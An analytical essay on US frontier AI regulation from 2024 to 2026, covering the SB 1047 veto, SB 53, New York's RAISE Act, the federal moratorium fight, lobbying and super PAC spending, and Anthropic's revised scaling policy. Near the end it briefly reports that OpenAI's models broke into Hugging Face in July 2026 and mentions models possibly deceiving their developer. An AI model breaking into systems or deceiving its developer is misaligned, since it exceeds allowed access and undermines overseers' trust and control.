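Newsom (2024) vetoed the bill on 29 September and gave three main reasons. The bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous, so it could give the public "a false sense of security". It did not take into account whether people used a model in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data. It also was not based on enough evidence about how AI systems and their abilities were developing.

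Newsom's first reason has some merit. The state could have lowered the computing threshold starting in 2027, but not the $100 million cost threshold, so the bill would not have covered a cheap but dangerous model. But covering such models would have burdened small developers, which is what the bill's other opponents feared most. Newsom's second reason resembles the argument IBM made to the Senate in 2023 and has the same flaw, because a model in everyday use can still help someone build a weapon.

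Newsom rejected one of the industry's arguments, that California had no role in regulating threats to national security. He wrote that a "California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing. He had signed more than a dozen narrower AI bills in the previous month. He also recruited a group of experts, including Li, to help the state design "workable guardrails", according to TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill*. Their work led to SB 53, the disclosure law he signed in 2025.

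Supporters concluded that the companies had wanted regulation only in the abstract. When the bill passed, Senator Scott Wiener described it in his office's *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor* as a "light touch" measure that wrote the largest companies' existing voluntary commitments into law. Kokotajlo and another former OpenAI researcher, William Saunders, complained that Altman had repeatedly called for regulation and then opposed it when a real bill appeared. This criticism fits OpenAI better than Google or Meta, neither of which had led the calls for licensing in 2023. OpenAI could answer that it had always wanted a federal law, but that position placed no burden on it while Congress was not offering one.

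OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, although some critics thought it would favour the largest companies. Andreessen Horowitz said it would burden start-ups and open-source projects "to the benefit of big tech". The three companies evidently did not expect the kind of gain that Salop and Scheffman described, or thought they could do better with a milder law or none. Their opposition counts against the idea that large developers welcome any rule that smaller ones would struggle to meet, though it does not prove that every earlier request for regulation was sincere.

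Anthropic's position is harder to classify. Its amendments reduced its own obligations, but they also reduced other developers', and it was willing to accept a law that would have bound it. Its opinion of the bill later worsened. In August 2024 Amodei praised the bill for letting each company decide the details of its safety protocol, but when Anthropic endorsed SB 53 a year later, it contrasted the new bill with the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts".

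## 2025: disclosure laws and the fight over a federal override

After Newsom's veto, the American debate shifted to what developers should have to publish, rather than whether they should need permission to release a model. California and New York both passed disclosure laws in 2025. That year, OpenAI, Google and others urged the federal government to override state rules on AI, and the House of Representatives voted to suspend those rules for ten years without replacing them with federal ones.

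### OpenAI's request to the White House

On 13 March 2025 OpenAI answered a White House call for ideas on AI policy. In the submission, Lehane (2025), the company's vice-president for global affairs, proposed a partnership between developers and the Commerce Department on a "purely voluntary and optional basis". The department would help companies test their models, share classified intelligence about threats and make it easier for them to win government contracts. Participating companies would also gain protection from state laws on the security of frontier models. Lehane's example of such a law was SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed six months earlier.

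In August 2024, OpenAI told California to leave the regulation of frontier AI to Congress. In its 2025 submission to the federal government, however, it did not ask for federal duties to replace the state ones. OpenAI said developers should follow clear technical standards and be held accountable when they don't, but the scheme it proposed was voluntary.

Lehane argued that state laws would help China, because a state can enforce them more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones. The same is true of a federal law, so his argument counts against binding limits in general. He also complained that 781 AI bills were already before the states that year. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Preemption Request Highlights State Laws’ Downsides* (2025) said that federal pre-emption could eliminate all of them instantly, but the figure counted every bill related to AI, while the protection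 OpenAI described covered only rules on frontier model security.

In its submission, Google asked the government to pre-empt a "chaotic patchwork" of state rules on frontier AI, according to TechTarget. Anthropic focused its submission on government testing of models, export controls on chips and security at AI laboratories.

### Altman returns to the Senate

On 8 May Altman testified before the Senate Commerce Committee, whose chairman, Ted Cruz of Texas, wanted as little regulation as possible. Cruz asked how harmful it would be to adopt "a heavy-handed prior approval government regulatory process", and Altman replied that it would be "disastrous" (Lima-Strong 2025, *Transcript*). On most of the points he had raised himself in May 2023, his answers were now different.

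| Subject | May 2023 | May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | An agency should license the most powerful models and be able to withdraw the licence | Prior approval of the kind Cruz described would be disastrous |
| Standards | The agency should set tests that a model must pass before release | The industry should work out standards first, and a government body could then adopt them |
| Outside checks | Independent experts should verify that a model meets the standards | Outside testing is an important part of OpenAI's own process |
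| General approach | Regulatory pressure should fall on the leading companies | One federal framework with a light touch |

Altman had some grounds to deny that he had reversed himself. Cruz's question described a bad system, and the licence Altman proposed in 2023 was only for future models approaching artificial general intelligence. But he made no exception for such models in 2025, although OpenAI's March submission had said that the American industry was approaching that level. When Brian Schatz of Hawaii asked whether self-regulation was enough, Altman said it was not and that some policy was good. He added that as he learned more about how the world works, he had become "more afraid that it could go too far".

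His main example of excess was Europe. He said OpenAI had an inside joke about launching products everywhere but the EU, where a model had to go through a long process. The AI Act's duties on general-purpose models had not yet taken effect, so the Act cannot have been the direct cause.

Brad Smith of Microsoft changed his position too. In 2023 he had proposed licences for models and data centres, but he now warned that requiring prior approval "would really slow innovation". Later in the hearing, though, he said the federal government should lead on product safety and "pre-release reviews".

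Competition from China might explain the change. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had released a strong open-weight model in January, and Altman told Cruz that America's lead was "not a huge amount of time". In the game described earlier, a stronger outsider gives a company less reason to ask for a law that would slow it down. But when Cruz asked about DeepSeek directly, Altman called it "not a huge deal". A simpler guess, from thezvi's commentary *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, is that Altman was representing his business and fitting in with the mood. Trump had revoked Biden's executive order, and the senators who controlled the committee wanted to hear about winning a race.

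### The ten-year moratorium

Cruz ended the hearing by asking the witnesses if they would support a ten-year "learning period" in which states could not pass comprehensive AI laws, or some other form of pre-emption. Altman said he was not sure what a learning period meant but that a single light-touch federal approach "sounds great to me". Smith favoured giving the country time.

Pre-emption rests on the clause of the US Constitution that makes federal law supreme. Congress can say outright that a federal law displaces state laws on a subject. Courts can also find that a federal law does so by implication, if nobody could obey both it and the state law or if Congress has regulated the whole field. A president cannot override state law on his own authority, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote to its submission that its plan would need an act of Congress.

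The effect of a federal override depends on what Congress puts in place of the state rules. A federal minimum lets states impose stricter rules. A single national standard replaces state laws with one set of duties, which would suit a company that objected only to complying with fifty different regimes. Congress can also forbid the states to act without adding any duties of its own, which would reduce the expected legal penalty for two companies racing each other to almost nothing.

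The moratorium was of the last kind. The House passed it by a single vote on 22 May, as part of President Trump's large tax and spending bill. It would have barred states for ten years from enforcing laws that regulated AI models or automated decisions, except for laws that made AI easier to deploy and general laws that treated it like any other technology. Senate rules limit this type of budget bill to taxing and spending, so Cruz rewrote the ban as a condition on federal broadband money. States that wanted a share of $500 million in new funds would have to stop enforcing their AI laws.

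Anthropic publicly opposed the moratorium. In a *New York Times* article on 5 June, Amodei called it "far too blunt an instrument". He expected AI to change the world fundamentally within a few years, and feared that the moratorium would leave the country with neither state laws nor a national policy. He wanted Congress to make frontier developers publish how they test for and reduce serious risks, and wrote that this federal standard could then supersede state laws.

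The *Financial Times* reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to pass the moratorium. OpenAI was less direct. Lehane wrote that the patchwork of state laws was not working. Altman told an audience in June that such a patchwork would probably be a real mess, though he thought some regulation of the gravest risks would be good.

Many state officials, including 17 Republican governors, objected to losing their powers. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, which protects musicians from AI imitations, negotiated a five-year version with Cruz and then abandoned it. Early on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

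### What SB 53 requires

The expert group that Newsom had appointed after vetoing SB 1047 published its report in June 2025, recommending a "trust but verify" approach. It compared AI developers with the tobacco companies, which had known that smoking causes cancer and concealed it. Developers know most about the dangers of their own models, so the group wanted the law to make them share that knowledge. Senator Wiener wrote the advice into a new bill, SB 53. Newsom signed it on 29 September, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

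The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) has six main parts.

1. Coverage. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning. If the company and its affiliates also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, it is a "large" frontier developer and has most of the duties. Brookings puts the number of such companies at about five to eight.
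2. Safety frameworks. A large developer must publish a framework, follow it and review it every year. The document explains how the company decides that a model could cause a catastrophe, what it does in response, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects unreleased weights from theft and how it manages risks from models that only its own staff use. If it changes the framework materially, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.
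3. Reports on models. Every frontier developer must publish basic facts about a new model when it releases it. A large one must add a summary of its risk assessments and say how far outsiders took part. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of risks from internal use, normally every three months.
4. Incident reports. A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, it must alert the authorities within 24 hours.
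5. Whistleblowers. A developer may not punish or silence employees responsible for managing these risks if they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and update the person who made the report every month.
6. Penalties. The attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation. Violations include breaking its own framework and making materially false statements about it, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith.

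The act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable danger that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaping control, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision.

SB 53 does not set a maximum level of risk or stop a company from releasing a dangerous model, as SB 1047 would have done. It also has gaps as a disclosure law. The theft of a model's weights counts as a critical incident, which developers must report, only if it causes death or injury. Smaller frontier developers must report incidents too, but the act's fines apply only to large ones.

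Wiener's bill had started out stronger. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists the concessions lawmakers made to opponents. They removed independent audits, which were due to start in 2030, and whistleblower protection for contractors. They also lowered the maximum fine, originally $10 million, and raised the revenue threshold, originally $100 million. The final maximum fine is less than 0.2 per cent of the annual revenue of any company subject to it.

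### Who supported SB 53

Anthropic endorsed the bill on 8 September, three days after the amendments that contained the last of these concessions. The committee listed no other frontier developer as either a supporter or an opponent.

Anthropic pointed out that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft had adopted practices similar to its own, but thought competition might tempt developers of increasingly powerful models to cut back on testing and disclosure. It argued that if the law required disclosure from everyone, no developer could gain by dropping it. Anthropic also wanted to go further than the bill, by requiring developers to give more detail about their tests and safeguards and by letting regulators update the rules.

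In OpenAI's letter to Newsom on 11 August, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025) asked California to treat a developer as complying with state requirements if it had signed the EU's code of practice or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. In a post about the letter, OpenAI (2025) asked readers to imagine the Space Race if California's aerospace industry had been "tangled in state-by-state regulations".

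OpenAI had announced in July that it would sign the European code, and had made a testing agreement with the US AI Safety Institute in 2024. Under its own proposal, it would have met California's requirements without doing anything new. In *The Safe Harbor Trap*, nomadsvagabonds called the request "a sophisticated attempt at regulatory arbitrage", meaning a search for the easiest regulator. That is too harsh for Europe, because the code's safety chapter is stricter than SB 53 in some respects and often requires outside evaluators. But under the code, developers report to the AI Office in Brussels, and a voluntary agreement with a federal agency carries no fines.

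The legislature gave OpenAI a small part of what it wanted. California can accept a federal rule on incident reports in place of its own if the federal rule is at least as strict and is meant to address catastrophic risk. A developer that chooses to follow the federal rule and then breaks it also violates the state act. The act has no similar provision for safety frameworks or for European law.

Three trade groups, the California Chamber of Commerce, CCIA and TechNet, said they would oppose the bill unless lawmakers amended it. They thought a $1 million penalty was too high for what might be a paperwork error, and wanted companies to have 60 days to correct a violation. They also objected to exempting small developers, arguing that a company like DeepSeek could build a dangerous model while earning little revenue.

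CCIA's members include Google and Meta, and the theory of raising rivals' costs would predict that a trade group would ask the state to regulate its members' smaller competitors. However, the groups had a respectable source for their argument, since Newsom's experts had also warned against thresholds based on company size, for the same reason. The theory also fits badly with the rest of the letter, in which the groups tried to make the bill cheaper for everyone to comply with.

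Meta and OpenAI, which had not endorsed the bill, praised it after Newsom signed it. Meta called it "a positive step" towards balanced regulation, according to Tech Policy Press. OpenAI said it was pleased that California had created "a critical path toward harmonization with the federal government", Fortune (2025) reported.

### Sacks accuses Anthropic

On 14 October David Sacks, then Trump's chief adviser on AI, wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He was replying to an essay by Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, about his fear of the systems the company was building. Sacks also said Anthropic was principally responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups.

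Amodei replied in a statement a week later that Anthropic preferred a single federal standard and had proposed one, but that Congress had not acted. SB 53 exempted companies with revenue below $500 million from its main duties. He also said that harming start-ups would make no commercial sense for Anthropic because tens of thousands of them were its customers.

Amodei had the better argument about start-ups. In Salop and Scheffman's model, the dominant firm gains because a rule burdens its small rivals, but SB 53 adds almost nothing to a small developer's costs and nothing to those of a company that only builds products on someone else's AI model. Anthropic would therefore pay its own compliance costs without getting a higher price in return. The company also could not have caused most of the frenzy, because OpenAI had counted its 781 bills by March, six months before Anthropic endorsed SB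 53.

Sacks's charge is more plausible if Anthropic's target is other large companies. A rule that requires everyone to do what Anthropic already does costs Anthropic less than it costs a rival that has published little. A mild law can also weaken demand for a strict one, but Anthropic probably would not have asked for more detailed disclosure if that had been its only aim.

The administration kept trying to override state AI laws. Republican leaders failed to add a pre-emption clause to the annual defence bill, and on 11 December Trump instead signed an executive order directing the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge those laws in court. He also directed the Commerce Department to identify the laws it considered most burdensome and withhold some broadband money from states that had them. The order could not repeal SB 53, which would remain law unless a court struck it down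 or Congress overrode it. Under its own terms, the act does not apply where federal law pre-empts it.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature had passed its own bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. It was closer to SB 1047 than to SB 53 because it barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Clark said Anthropic had no official position, but he worried that the bill was too broad and that smaller companies might face fines for minor errors. The bill's sponsors replied that it did not apply to small companies.

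Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December, after its sponsors agreed to rewrite it. New York governors often sign a bill on condition that the legislature amend it in the next session, and the legislature amended this one early in 2026. The new version closely follows California's law.

| | SB 53 | RAISE as passed in June 2025 | RAISE as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main test for coverage | 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | More than $100 million spent on computing to train frontier models | 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue |
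| Power to forbid a release | None | Ban on releasing models with an unreasonable risk | None |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | $1 million | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 90 days after signature | 1 January 2027 |

The amendments also added an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the amended act and called for a federal law. Two of the largest states now had nearly the same rules, which somewhat weakened the complaint about a patchwork of state laws, at least for frontier safety. A company can meet both states' deadlines by reporting every incident within 72 hours. But New York aligned its rules by adopting the weaker of the two approaches and dropping its ban on unsafe releases.

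### What changes when companies already comply

Complying with SB 53 added little work or expense for the leading developers, because most had already promised to do much of what it requires. Wiener's office noted in a California State Senate press release that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had made voluntary safety commitments. Anthropic already employed people to maintain a framework and publish test results with its new models. It mainly had to adapt these documents, set up reporting channels and pay lawyers. On 19 December it became the first major developer to publish a plan for complying with the act, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025).

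The act still makes those promises harder to break. Before 2026, a developer under pressure from a rival could ignore its own framework, or quietly stop publishing one, and suffer only embarrassment. Now it must publicly explain any change that weakens the framework, and it risks a lawsuit if its actions contradict its statements. Companies that never made such promises must now make them in writing. The state also learns about models that developers use internally but have not released, and the act protects employees who manage the risks if they contradict their company's account.

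This arrangement is weak because each company writes the rules it has to follow. A developer that promises to stop at a precise danger level can break its promise much more easily than one that promises to "consider appropriate measures". The act therefore slightly penalises precision, and only a reader who compares frameworks is likely to notice. The more detailed disclosure that Anthropic requested would have helped, as would the audits that lawmakers removed.

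Disclosure could also help companies slow down together, since Fudenberg and Koh found that safe pacing is easier when rivals can see each other's progress. SB 53 provides only part of that visibility. Rivals can read a developer's report on a released model, but its summaries of risks from internal use go to the state in confidence. This confidentiality protects trade secrets and security, but it also keeps developers from knowing what their competitors have built and not yet released.

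OpenAI later found SB 53 too narrow. In July 2026, the company's models broke into Hugging Face. Nobody was hurt, so the act probably did not require OpenAI to report the break-in unless the models had also deceived the company in a way that raised the risk of a catastrophe. Fortune (2026) reports that in August OpenAI asked California to add rules to the act. According to Goryachev, the company wanted developers to monitor frontier models during training and testing, before any release, and to meet stronger cybersecurity requirements.

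## Lobbying and campaign money, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI welcomed the final version of New York's RAISE Act. At about the same time, a political fund was paying for advertisements against Alex Bores, the state legislator who had sponsored the act and was running for Congress. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was one of the fund's largest donors, and OpenAI said the money was his own. Anthropic gave $40 million to a group that wanted stricter rules, and said none of it could be used to elect anyone.

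### Lobbying in Washington

Companies that lobby the federal government must report their spending every quarter. OpenAI and Anthropic hardly lobbied a few years ago, but in the first quarter of 2026 each spent more than in any previous quarter, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). The older technology companies still spent far more. The figures below come from Issue One, a group that campaigns against the influence of money in politics. Tech Oversight, which campaigns against the large technology companies, republished the first-quarter figures.

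| Company | January to March 2026 | April to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $7.1 million | nearly $6 million |
| Alphabet (Google) | $4.1 million | $5.3 million |
| Microsoft | $2.6 million | about $3 million |
| Anthropic | $1.6 million | $1.97 million |
| Nvidia | $1.3 million | $1.25 million |
| OpenAI | $1 million | $1.2 million |

In 2025, Alphabet spent $13.1 million on lobbying, Microsoft $9.4 million and Nvidia $4.9 million, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. Nvidia's total was seven times what it spent in 2024. Anthropic spent more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet* puts Anthropic's half-year total at $3.53 million, nearly triple the year before, and OpenAI's at $2.22 million, nearly double. *Meta tops Big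 Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) puts Meta's spending from July to September at $5.9 million, more than the half-year totals of Anthropic and OpenAI combined.

These filings list the subjects a company lobbied on, but not how much it spent on each or what it asked for. A company that wants a strict law and one that wants to stop it would therefore file much the same report. The subjects in Anthropic's filing for the second quarter of 2026 included export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards. Meta's totals include spending on content moderation, digital taxes, trade and privacy, so they don't show how much it spent on AI. The filings also leave out lobbying of state governments, although California and New York passed the main American laws on frontier AI.

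Two counts of AI companies' lobbying spending both show a steep rise but differ on the totals. The Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* says that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million between them in the third quarter of 2026, 23 per cent more than in the second. That implies about $6.1 million for the second quarter, while Issue One's figures for the same three companies add up to $4.4 million. By the Project's count, the three have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026.

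Groups that wanted more regulation were sometimes the bigger spenders on campaigns. This contradicts what Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI Action, a group that favours regulation, told the Project On Government Oversight, that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". Campaign money from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and from Anthropic was also much larger than either company's lobbying spending. Brockman and his wife gave Leading the Future, the fund that opposed Bores, about eleven times what OpenAI spent on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026. Anthropic's $40 million in campaign money was about eleven times what it spent on lobbying in the same months.

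### The political funds

Most of this money went through super PACs, which are committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on advertisements for or against candidates as long as they do not coordinate with the candidates. Super PACs must name their donors, but many work alongside non-profit groups known as 501(c)(4)s, which can usually keep their donors secret.

Leading the Future began in August 2025 with a budget of about $100 million. The group wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. Fortune (2025) reported that the group would support friendly candidates from both parties and oppose politicians it saw as holding the industry back. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* shows that its main committee had raised $75.5 million by 31 March 2026, almost all of it from four people. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the venture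 capital firm that had fought SB 1047, gave $25 million each, and Greg and Anna Brockman gave $12.5 million each.

The full size of the network is less clear. It said it had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, but the main committee's filing showed only $50.3 million, according to NOTUS. The larger figure included affiliated committees and non-profits, one of which, Build American AI, does not have to disclose its donors, as Citation Needed notes. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), summarising an investigation by The Intercept, says the network also routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies. A watchdog group alleges that this broke disclosure rules.

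Meta set up its own committees and concentrated on the states. When it launched the American Technology Excellence Project in 2025, the strategist in charge said the country needed state legislators "who will champion our tech future", according to Quartz. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* cites a *New York Times* report that Meta had set aside $65 million to elect AI-friendly state officials in 2026. The money moved through several committees, including the Forge the Future Project, which reported $2.8 million in contributions and $1.4 million in spending for early 2026, according to ProPublica's *Forge the Future Project*. Meta had never led the calls for binding limits, so its spending was at least consistent with its public position.

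Public First, a network of super PACs, and its non-profit arm, Public First Action, formed to counter Leading the Future. When Anthropic made its first gift of $20 million to the non-profit, in February 2026, Anthropic (2026) listed the policies that the group would support:

- Developers should have to tell the public more about how they manage the risks of their models.
- Congress should pass a strong federal framework, and should not override state laws unless it puts stronger safeguards in their place.
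- The government should restrict exports of AI chips.
- Early rules should concentrate on biological weapons and cyberattacks.

Public First Action said on 30 June that it had raised more than $80 million, a quarter of it in the previous ten days, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). By then, Anthropic had supplied no more than a quarter of the total. Three weeks later it gave another $20 million. Anthropic (2026) repeated Amodei's call for a government power to block dangerous models when it announced the second gift.

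### Company money and personal money

OpenAI and Anthropic both say that they have not paid for anyone's election campaign. In *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy*, published on 1 June 2026, OpenAI said that it had given nothing to super PACs or candidates and had no employee-funded political committee. It said that Brockman and his wife supported Leading the Future personally, that OpenAI did not direct the fund or have visibility into its operations, and that no outside group represented its views. Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, had told staff in February that OpenAI would not give to such groups. Gold reports in *Why OpenAI says it isn't spending on Super PACs* that Lehane told CNN the company wanted to keep control of its political spending.

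There is no evidence that OpenAI's own money went to Leading the Future, but the company was closer to the fund than its statement suggests. According to Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future*, Lehane was one of the people who advised on setting it up. People in AI policy also believed he had chosen Josh Vlasto, one of its two leaders, and neither OpenAI nor the fund denied this when asked. Lehane had also written OpenAI's 2025 request for protection from state laws. The fund's spending is therefore better evidence of what some of OpenAI's leaders and investors wanted than of what the company had decided. The company and the fund clearly differed on the RAISE Act, at least in public.

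Anthropic gave company money to the non-profit, not to a super PAC. In July it said that neither of its gifts could be used to influence any candidate's election. It had not mentioned this restriction when it announced the first gift, and Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) reported that gift as support for candidates. The restriction may also matter less than it appears to, because if Anthropic pays for a group's research and public education, the group can spend more of its other donors' money on elections.

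Amodei separately gave $1 million of his own money to Public First, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). Anthropic also set up AnthroPAC in April, which gives to candidates from both parties. Employees fund it through voluntary contributions, which federal law caps at $5,000 per employee per year (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates*, 2026). Anthropic said its support for Public First Action was not for its own benefit, because effective rules would mean more scrutiny of companies like itself.

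### The Bores race

The two networks opposed each other in New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan, where Jerry Nadler was retiring. The district is heavily Democratic, so the party's primary on 23 June 2026 would in practice decide who took the seat. Leading the Future made Bores its main national target and spent more than $8.1 million against him. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Fortune (2026) counted $19 million for him by including other committees that favoured AI safety, such as You Can Push Back, founded by the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen.

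Bores denied being a proxy in a fight between OpenAI and Anthropic. "This isn't one company versus another, this is one ideology versus another," he said in a statement quoted by Newsday. The primary became the second most expensive on record for a House seat, according to the Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler*.

Bores lost to Micah Lasher, another member of the state assembly, by about four percentage points. Leading the Future got the result it wanted, but its money may not have been the reason. AI groups spent roughly twice as much for Bores as against him, and Lasher had other advantages, any of which could have decided such a close race. City & State's *Micah takes Manhattan* (2026) notes that he was Nadler's chosen successor and had once worked for Governor Hochul. NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler's Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* reports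 that a super PAC backed by Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, spent $10 million on his behalf.

The result did little to change how the district's representative would vote on AI, because Lasher had campaigned on AI safety too. The fund may have cared more about frightening other politicians. It had copied the approach of Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent heavily in 2024 to punish candidates who wanted to regulate the industry. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) cast doubt on whether future candidates would avoid the subject, since the attacks had made Bores nationally known. Bores told The Intercept that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

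### The November 2026 midterms

Until the summer, the industry's funds appeared to be winning. In April, *AI Super PACs Are Unleashing Millions to Tilt Primaries in Their Favor* (Shaw, 2026) found that they had won nearly all the races they had entered. But a fund can improve its record by backing candidates who would have won anyway. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows this for Fairshake, which won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

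Leading the Future and Public First spent $50.7 million on the primaries, including $21.3 million on Bores. After that they became cautious. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5 per cent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. Campaign finance experts told him that the super PACs had realised how unpopular AI had become. According to Stan, Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats.

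Leading the Future's largest effort in a competitive race failed. In South Carolina, committees linked to the fund backed Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate, who lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Stan puts the spending at $4.8 million, while *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) puts it at nearly $4.1 million. In North Carolina, Leading the Future had spent $509,000 to help Laurie Buckhout win a Republican House primary, but she lost the general election in November.

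Public First had mixed results. It spent $600,000 against Gabe Evans, a Republican congressman from Colorado, who lost his seat to Manny Rutinel, a Democrat. It also put $960,000 into the primary campaign of Rhett Marques, an Alabama Republican who then lost to the sitting Democrat. Public First nevertheless called the elections "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts".

The election results do not support so strong a claim. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that Democrats won control of Congress and that most of the Republicans whom either network supported in close races lost. A national swing between the parties would explain those losses at least as well as voters' views on AI law. Voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures, but someone who objects to a data centre nearby does not necessarily want audits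 or licences for AI models.

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats over the election cycle, according to White's tracker. Leading the Future had just over $20 million left at the end. Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

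## January to August 2026: from disclosure to power to block a model

At the start of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were calling for a federal law to accompany the disclosure acts in California and New York. Over the next few months, Anthropic weakened a promise about its own conduct. By June, OpenAI wanted compulsory federal testing, and Anthropic wanted the government to be able to block a dangerous model.

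### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic first published its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It described levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each level required. As GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

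Anthropic dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks all frontier developers should do. The first group includes publishing a risk report every three to six months and maintaining its protections against chemical and biological misuse. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the second group alone. It still promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations:

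1. Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then wait until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, but only while it believes it has a significant lead.
2. Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument. It will then wait until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

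The policy does not promise a delay if a close rival is careless, or if nobody can tell how careful it is. In terms of the earlier game, Anthropic promises to slow down if its rivals do, or if they are too far behind to matter. The promise to slow down when rivals do has some value, because a purely selfish firm would race even against a rival that had slowed. But a single secretive competitor is enough to release Anthropic from that promise. New legislation is not a formal condition, though a law that made every developer prove its models safe would create the situation in which the promise applies. Anthropic wrote that the best way to carry out its industry-wide recommendations was probably for third parties to govern all frontier developers.

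Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change when it announced the new policy. First, its tests often could not show whether a model had reached a dangerous level. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but that did not prove they could help someone make a weapon. Second, governments had moved slowly. Third, one company might be unable to provide some safeguards alone, such as protecting a model from the most capable state hackers. An executive told TIME more bluntly that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

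Zvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a person who had pushed for the change replies that the old policy had always warned that Anthropic might revise its key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. That person also accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it could still pause whenever it saw fit, though this had never been in doubt.

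The first reason is the weakest, since Anthropic had been applying the stricter safeguards whenever its tests were unclear and could have kept doing so. The third is stronger, because a company that promises to wait for safeguards no company can build alone would have to stop indefinitely while others carry on. A company would have made this change whether it was worried about reckless rivals or found its promise too expensive.

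### Why the requests grew

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the essay Anthropic released with its June proposal, Amodei explained why he now wanted more than disclosure. He wrote that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the dangers would take or how best to test for them, so a detailed law might have created pointless work and missed the real risks. He thought Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, had ended that uncertainty for cybersecurity. Anthropic says the model found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser. Amodei expected that biological risks might soon follow.

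His account omits his July 2023 Senate testimony, in which he asked for mandatory safety tests before release. The June proposal was therefore partly a return to his earlier position.

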